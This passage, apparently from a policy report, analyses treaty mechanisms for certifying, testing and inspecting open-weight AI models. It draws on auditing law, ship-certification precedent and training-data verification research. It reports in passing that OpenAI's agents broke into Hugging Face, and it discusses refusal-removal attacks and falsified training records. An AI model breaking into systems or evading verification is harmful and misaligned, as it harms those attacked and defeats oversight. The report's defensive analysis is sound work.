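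Under the final law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an ordinary audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which is close to an application certificate. Verifiers assess the risks of the model itself, which is closer to a performance certificate. But each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation. In a treaty, this would let verifiers compete for customers by offering easy tests, so the annex should specify the method.

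The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers, though Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to move faster. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that take into account failings such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier.

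If a model causes harm, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. The first draft made certification a defence against liability, and the next made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. The final version is a better guide for a treaty based on due diligence, because if certificates were conclusive, governments would be encouraged to look for whichever was easiest to get. Under a withholding rule, an honest pass does protect the state, so the quality of the test matters more.

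In November 2026 a California state report written with four outside experts recommended that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. These recommendations are not binding and would need legislation. The report also proposes letting officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, but this power would be of little use once the weights were public.

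### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 813 lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but forbids payment that depends on the result. This stops a company from buying a pass, but a verifier may still want to please the company to win its next contract. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

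Auditors may also need a company's products to do their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR investigated the incident using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

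The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would address the pressure more directly than a rule about fees. Under a treaty, developers could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the national authority could choose the verifier by lot and pay it from the fund. The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to support CalCompute, a public computing scheme. A treaty could use a similar surcharge to buy computing power for testers, who could then run open weights without needing free access from the developer.

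### Results that could help an attacker

A full test report describes how to convert the model. This hardly matters for removing refusals, because the methods are public and Hossain and colleagues have published their code. They also reported that the attack that trains on conflicting instructions worked best on 14 of 21 models. But in biology, the testers' dataset and successful settings could save a converter months of work.

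SB 813 suggests a partial solution. Verifiers may redact their annual reports to the state to protect interests such as public safety, cybersecurity and trade secrets. They must keep the full text for five years and describe and justify each redaction as far as those interests allow. A treaty could similarly require certifiers to publish the score, budget and date of each test but give the recipe only to national authorities. Outside researchers would then have less to scrutinise, so a few should have access to the full file under a duty of confidentiality.

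Each successful attack also leaves the testers with a converted model. They should run the attacks on machines without internet access and delete the converted model's weights afterwards, keeping only what another institute would need to repeat the test.

### Ship certificates and port inspection

Ship safety certification is a well-tested treaty precedent for dividing certification work between states. Under the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, each ship carries safety certificates from its flag state, the country where the owner has registered it. The flag state may use its own surveyors or delegate the work to a private classification society such as Lloyd's Register, which the shipowner usually pays. Either way, the flag state must "fully guarantee" the survey. A passenger ship's certificate lasts up to 12 months, while cargo ships can have certificates for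 up to five years, with further surveys during that period. A ship's certificates lapse if it moves to another flag.

Other parties must accept a valid certificate as if they had issued it themselves, but they may check it when the ship is in port. If port officers have clear grounds to believe the ship doesn't match its certificate, they can keep it from sailing until it is safe. The owner can claim compensation for undue delay. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, port authorities in Europe and Canada share their inspection results and rank flag states by how often their ships are detained. An owner who registers a ship in a lenient state can therefore expect more trouble in port.

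The system does not catch every unsafe ship. The tanker *Erika* had valid certificates when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later convicted RINA, the Italian classification society that had certified the ship's condition, of negligence. The conviction is a useful precedent because verifiers who could be taken to court for careless certification have a reason to resist pressure from their customers.

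A treaty on released models could use the same basic arrangement. The developer's home state would issue the certificate and be responsible for it, even if a private verifier did the testing. Foreign inspectors would have an easier job than port officers, since they could use the fingerprint to confirm that they have exactly the file the certifier tested. But they could not detain a model after its release the way port officers can detain a ship, so they would have to check it beforehand. The home state could announce a provisional certificate 30 days before release and let other parties' institutes attack the model during that time. The certificate would become final only if none of them reported a successful attack within the budget.

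### When the institutes belong to rivals

The United States and China would hesitate to let each other's institutes attack an unreleased model. But an open-weight developer has much less to protect than a closed one, because it plans to release the same weights to everyone a month later. The serious risk is that the model proves dangerous after the rival already has a copy. The home state's institute should therefore test first and share only models that pass. Some risk would remain, because the foreign institute may find an attack that the home institute missed.

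Rivals also need less trust in one another because they can test each other's claims. An institute that says it has broken a safeguard can share its data and settings so that the home institute can repeat the attack, which would make it hard to block a competitor's release with a false claim. A claim that a model passed is harder to confirm, but rivals have a strong incentive to look for an attack that disproves it.

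The arrangement depends on institutes reporting what they find. A state whose institute finds a successful attack might prefer to stay silent, let the release go ahead and convert the model for its own use. If several institutes test the model, another may find and report the same attack, but it would be hard to prove that the first institute had concealed it.

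## Checking compliance on models that are already public

If one state certifies a model, the others will want to check the certificate, and open-weight models seem unusually easy to check. In June 2026 Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect such models and test them against a standard, so the United States and China would need neither "blind trust" nor specialised infrastructure. A government testing a released model has the same file as everyone else, whereas to test a foreign closed model it has to ask the developer, who may show it a different version from the one customers use.

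The argument holds for how a model behaves. But a treaty may also regulate what the developer did before release, and the weights give little evidence of that. What an inspector can establish differs from claim to claim:

| Claim | What the weights alone can show | What the developer's records can add | What may stay open even with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published file is the certified one | A match or mismatch of fingerprints | Nothing needed | Nothing |
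| The model resists the stated attack | One success within the budget disproves it; failures only support it | Logs for repeating the certifier's attacks | Whether an untried attack would work |
| The developer filtered the training data | Gaps in knowledge, which a weak model also has | The data, the filter's logs, copies saved during training | Whether a little undeclared data went in |
| The developer applied a listed method | At most a hint, such as an odd loss of general ability | Weights from before and after, training settings | Little, if the records are genuine |
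| The developer knew of a weakness before release | Nothing | Dated test reports and messages | What people knew but never wrote down |
| The developer had no better safeguard | Nothing | A better method, if someone recorded it | Whether it held one back and kept it out of the records |

The Wire China's argument therefore works well for the budget clause, because compliance depends on whether the model resists a stated attack. It is much weaker for prescribed measures and due diligence, where a breach depends on what the developer and the government did.

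The hardest thing to prove is that the developer held back a better safeguard. If inspectors find one in the company's files, they still have to decide whether it was ready for use. If they find none, the research may be in a sister company, or nobody may have written it down. A treaty could require a senior manager to sign a list of every safeguard the company has tested on any model. Signing a false list would then be an offence under domestic law, though it would probably be discovered only if an employee disclosed it.

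### What outside testers already do

In 2026 several government and private testers published findings on released Chinese models. One of the most detailed reports is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and dated its report 8 July. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model OpenAI had released the previous December. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

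Other testers rated GLM-5.2's abilities similarly. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed its cyber skills in the same range as those of GPT-5.2 and two other American models, but found it less reliable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's evaluation of general ability had put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind. The British and American institutes also jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

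Findings on safeguards are harder to reconcile. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that weren't framed as malicious. Both findings can be true because the tasks differed, but two governments in a dispute could each cite the finding that supported their position.

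In December, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of 17 tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

These evaluations show that outsiders can obtain a model, run it and compare it with others within weeks, but they don't amount to a treaty inspection. CAISI left the refusals in the weights intact and called its safeguard results a lower bound, since anyone who hosts the model can remove the refusals. Hossain and colleagues did test tampering, and one script can run all their attacks on any model on the hosting site Hugging Face, given its address. But they mainly tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

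The largest models need special infrastructure. Just loading the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 40 Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, and fine-tuning it would need more. A small state could rent the chips, but it would need money and a supplier willing to host the work.

Institutes can also lose their independence or stop publishing their research. In November, the Associated Press reported that the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A treaty that relied on one national institute would be vulnerable to these problems, so several institutes should be able to inspect the same model.

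### Verifying claims about training data

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes learn a material's history by analyzing samples of it. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the agency's sample analysis indicated that it had done so several times. An inspector of AI models would like to examine a model's weights in the same way, to learn whether the developer had trained it on a forbidden document.

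*Membership inference* is an attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular document. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text, so the tester checks whether its error on the document is suspiciously low. *RepoMark* (2025) explains that the main difficulty is setting the threshold. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they know which documents the model has seen, but a real auditor doesn't know this and so has no guarantee about how often the test will give a false positive.

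*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that a high score may come from closely related texts. It concludes that a score from the model alone is not valid proof that the developer used a particular record. This problem matters more for copyright than for a filtering rule, since a good filter would remove near copies too. But a harmless text on the same subject, which the filter was right to keep, might also raise the score.

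GLM-5.2 has already prompted such a dispute. Researchers at the security company Graphistry found that its answers correlated unusually closely with those of two American models, and suggested that Z.ai had trained it on those models' output. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The technology site DIGIT notes that the findings don't establish unauthorised copying. Outsiders could not confirm the suspicion without Z.ai's records.

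*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) warned that a developer may be able to falsify its training records by constructing a fictitious history that leads to exactly the same weights. Checking the records by repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so a verifier needs a method that takes less.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check what data a model was trained on. The developer hands over its data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It must also have derived the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one character of the data would change the whole order, so it is extremely hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

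The verifier next tests whether each checkpoint really followed from the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues found that a model does especially well on text it has just read, and that this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it for a document d and weights W as

M(d, W) = (average error on comparable unseen text) − (error on d)

When a developer reports its real checkpoints, M tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model reads d, whereas invented checkpoints lack this jump. Checking 1% of the data this way and testing the data order together take about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, which would cost $1.3 million for a $100 million run. The verifier can also retrain the model over a few suspicious stretches between checkpoints and check whether this produces nearly the same weights.

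This method catches large lies better than small ones. A developer that skipped the strictest biology filter would leave about 8% of its documents undeclared, spread over the whole run, and retraining a few stretches should expose it. But suppose the developer hid a modest amount of hazardous text in 10 of 1,000 stretches, too little to make the weights move unusually far. A verifier who retrained 20 stretches at random would have only a

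1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of hitting one. Choi and colleagues concede that their method does not address small additions. This is a serious gap for a filtering rule, because detailed scientific knowledge can come from a small number of documents.

Choi and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The data-order check doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist in advance. The verifier also sees the developer's data and code, and the researchers left the question of how to keep these confidential to later work.

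Newer research tries to solve the confidentiality problem with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which the developer fixes its dataset and weights cryptographically and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data. Under a treaty, the auditor would ideally ask how many documents in the dataset the Schedule A filter flags, and the answer should be zero.

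*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation for now, so it proves something easier. The developer fixes the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. That would be useful for a closed model, but it adds nothing for a released one, since an inspector can run the texts through the model directly. It also doesn't reveal which data produced the weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to authorised training datasets without disclosing the datasets. That could reassure a hospital that its model had learned from approved records, but a treaty inspector mainly worries that the model was also trained on something unapproved.

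Until such proofs become affordable, a treaty will have to rely on people with access to the records. It can at least make those records hard to rewrite by requiring developers to deposit fingerprints of their data files with the national authority before training starts.

### Inspecting one model

For the sample certificate of February 2027, State A spent $400,000 on 1,200 runs and recorded a worst score of 24, below the danger level of 60. A year later, State B suspects that the safeguard is worthless and begins an inspection.

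To check that the public model is the one State A tested, State B downloads it from the developer's own page and computes its fingerprint with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint, so a match with the fingerprint in the certificate establishes that State A tested this file. Large models are split into many files, and the certificate needs a fingerprint for each.

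A fingerprint mismatch may be innocent. Repackaging a model in another format changes the fingerprint even if every weight stays the same, and rounding changes both the weights and the fingerprint. CAISI ran a rounded version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, so CAISI's results would not strictly apply to a certificate for the unrounded version. If the weights really differ and the developer posted them, the developer has released an uncertified model. Under a withholding rule, that release is already a breach, and State B doesn't need to check anything further.

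To repeat State A's test, State B's testers first check their own setup, as CAISI did by reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on two benchmarks. They then rerun the attacks in State A's logs. State A kept its harmful test data secret, so it must either share that data under a duty of confidentiality or let the testers work in its laboratory. Afterwards, State B spends the same budget on attacks of its own.

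Honest testers often get different results for the same model. CAISI notes that its scores on one coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits. On maths tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai. The annex should therefore specify the test setup and how much variation is acceptable. If the certificate records a score of 24 and State A's attacks now give 26, there is no reason for concern, but a score of 70 would mean that State A made a serious mistake or lied.

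A success with one of State B's own attacks is harder to interpret. Suppose one in 1,000 possible settings breaks the safeguard and each state tries 1,200 at random. State A misses them all with probability 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30, and State B finds at least one with probability 0.70. The chance that both happen is

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

So about a fifth of inspections of such a model would contradict a perfectly honest certificate.

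*Requesting the records.* State B can now ask for the filter's logs, the training settings, the checkpoints and the developer's own test reports. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on *managed access*, an inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or log off its computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. A developer could similarly let inspectors search its data in a sealed room and take away only the answers. It has less to protect than the developer of a closed model, because its final weights are already public.

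If the developer refuses or claims to have lost the files, the treaty should treat this as a breach of the duty to keep records. Otherwise a developer with something to hide would benefit from deleting them. A tribunal could also draw inferences from the missing files. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice let the injured state rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where direct proof might have been found.

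How inspectors decide whether there was a breach depends on the type of obligation. Under the budget clause, one successful attack within the stated budget is enough for a breach. Under a withholding rule, State A is protected if it honestly passed the test, so the decision depends on whether its logs are genuine. If the treaty prescribes measures, the inspectors check whether the developer took them, regardless of what State B's attack achieved. Under due diligence, they have to judge whether State A should have anticipated that attack.

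### A failed safeguard or a missing one

If a treaty prescribes specific measures, a developer breaches it by never applying a listed safeguard, but not by applying one that fails. The resulting models can be nearly indistinguishable. If the attack succeeds and the records are gone, examining the model may therefore not show whether the developer applied a safeguard as it claims.

In TamperBench, both defended and undefended models had worst scores above 0.74, so an inspector who measured 0.8 could not tell from that score whether anyone had tried to protect the model.

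A calculation makes the problem clearer. Suppose a properly applied safeguard still fails the test nine times out of ten, while an unprotected model always fails. If an inspector initially thinks it equally likely that the developer applied the safeguard or skipped it, a failed test raises the probability that the developer skipped it to only

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

If the safeguard failed only one time in ten, the same result would raise the probability to 0.91. Better safeguards would therefore make compliance easier to check.

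Some safeguards have side effects that might help show whether they were applied. The Llama model defended with TAR, for instance, lost more than half its score on a test of general knowledge. Such a loss is weak evidence of a safeguard, though, because careless fine-tuning can damage a model just as badly.

The best remedy is to make developers keep the weights from just before they applied the safeguard. Inspectors can then repeat the recorded step and compare the outcome with the published model. Choi and colleagues use a suitable measure for stretches of ordinary training. If W₀ is the earlier set of weights, W the published set and Ŵ the inspectors' result, the error is

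‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

This measure is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that training moved the weights. A value near zero supports the developer's account, though it will rarely be exactly zero because chips introduce small random differences. Repeating the step shouldn't take much compute, since developers usually add safeguards in a short final phase. Repeating it would be harder for refusals trained by reinforcement learning.

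### Judging by what was known at release or now

State B inspected the model a year after its release. If the cost of computing halves every two years, State B's $400,000 bought about 1.4 times as much computing as the same sum bought State A, and its testers could also use another year of research on attacks. The treaty has to state whether an attack made with these advantages counts against State A.

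If the parties judge compliance by what was known at release, State A can tell whether it complies on the day it allows the release. But this standard gives developers a reason to avoid learning about weaknesses. A developer that tests very little will know of very few, and one that hears about a forthcoming attack has a reason to release its model first. The parties should therefore judge compliance by what a competent tester could have discovered at the time, whether or not the developer looked.

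Even this lenient rule would catch some failures. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost completely in outside tests, and that the model still had a weakness publicly known from an earlier model.

Judging released models by present knowledge would push developers to build in a larger safety margin. But the risk of breach would grow with time after every release, and the developer could do nothing to reduce it. Only states that released nothing, or only weak models, would be safe. A government might discourage its own researchers from publishing new attacks, because each could put the country in breach. Rival states would have a reason to pay for that research.

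The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, contains a compromise that fits released weights rather well. It generally exempts a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The developer of an online model keeps control and therefore has to keep up with research, whereas a developer who releases a model's weights gives up control that day and is judged only by the knowledge available then.

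A treaty could judge whether a developer breached its obligations by considering only the attacks available when the model was released. It could then use the results of current attacks to decide what happens next, such as whether hosting sites keep the model and what the developer must do before its next release. Inspectors would need the old tools to judge a breach this way, so the authority should archive the attack software used for each certificate and state the attack budget in arithmetic operations as well as dollars. Without these records, inspectors in 2032 would be unable to reconstruct what someone converting a model could have done in 2027.

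### Models published before the treaty

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state for acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force for that state. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), holding that Senegal's duty to prosecute under the Convention against Torture covered only torture committed after the convention bound Senegal in 1987. Likewise, releasing a model's weights in 2026 could not breach a treaty that entered into force in 2028. Copies would still be in use, but under Article 14 of the articles on state responsibility, a completed act does not become a continuing breach merely because its effects continue.

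Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not by default apply to situations that ended before it entered into force. An old model that is still on a hosting site on that date is a continuing situation, so the parties could require sites to label or remove it without applying the treaty retroactively. Deadlines like those for old stocks of plastic explosives would not work for copies that people already hold.

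The parties also need a *declared baseline*, a list of the covered models that each state's developers had already released, with the date and fingerprints of every file. Otherwise, a developer could publish a new model in 2029 and claim that it had been circulating since 2027. An inspector can check such a claim by comparing the model's fingerprints with those on the list. Mirrors and re-uploads of a listed file would not count as new releases.

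A standard test result for each listed model would also be useful, since later disputes may depend on how dangerous the old models were, but few developers could supply one. At $100 a run, TamperBench's 360 runs per model would cost about $31 million for the 857 Chinese models in the SemiAnalysis count that Actualno cites. A capability threshold would exclude most of these models and considerably reduce the cost.

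Announcing a baseline may prompt developers to rush to publish models before it closes. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention gives some protection, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it. It would be safer to close the baseline on the day the parties adopt the text, and to state expressly that the duties apply to anything released later. Article 28 permits this if the parties make their intention clear.

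Developers should have the full duty for new versions of old models, because otherwise they could retrain a listed model and publish the result as an update. However, this duty could discourage useful repairs, such as a version that refuses more biology requests. Exempting updates that score no worse than the listed version would solve most of this problem. Every update should be compared with the listed version, so that a series of small updates cannot gradually make the model more dangerous.

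### What a finding of breach can achieve

Reparation in international law usually aims to restore the situation that existed before the breach. Article 35 of the articles on state responsibility makes an exception where restoration is materially impossible, which is the case once strangers have copied a model's weights. The remaining measures can reduce the harm or make another breach less likely.

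*Removal from hosting sites.* The releasing state can order its developer to take down the official copy, but other copies may be on sites in other countries, so the treaty needs to oblige every party to act against hosts in its own territory. A site can use a file's fingerprint to automatically block further uploads of it, but changing a single weight gets around the block, so removal mainly stops casual users. The Wire China notes that China bans Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies. National measures against one site evidently do little to contain the spread of models. At least one institute should keep a copy of any removed model in case later inspections need it.

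Other governments can use a quick warning even when nobody can recall the model. If an inspection finds that a model is good at exploiting a certain type of software flaw, hospitals and power companies can repair those flaws first. The public warning should name the danger but leave out the method that revealed it. Warnings work best in cybersecurity, where defenders can respond within days.

A state must compensate victims for financial losses that they can prove its breach caused. If they cannot prove this, a tribunal can still give *satisfaction*, such as a formal declaration that the state broke its promise. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, the tribunal declared that France had breached its obligations, but did not order it to send its agents back to the island because the three years had already expired. The tribunal also recommended that France make an initial contribution of two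 million US dollars to a friendship fund. After a bad release, a comparable payment could fund testing or help people harmed by converted models.

Stricter terms for the next release are probably the most effective remedy, since a developer that publishes one model usually wants to publish another. Lawyers would call such terms guarantees of non-repetition. In *LaGrand* (2001), the International Court of Justice accepted an American programme of training and instructions as such a guarantee, after the United States had failed to inform two German prisoners of their right to consular help. For a model developer, the terms could include a longer notice period, a larger attack budget and testers chosen by another party.

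Companies have already delayed releases voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. After a breach, a treaty body could require a longer delay and have outsiders confirm that the controls had improved.

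The terms should be in a public document that the developer doesn't control. DeepSeek published its release policy on the evening of 3 December 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the policy had disappeared from the company's website by the next day. Guancha relied on a copy that social media users had saved.
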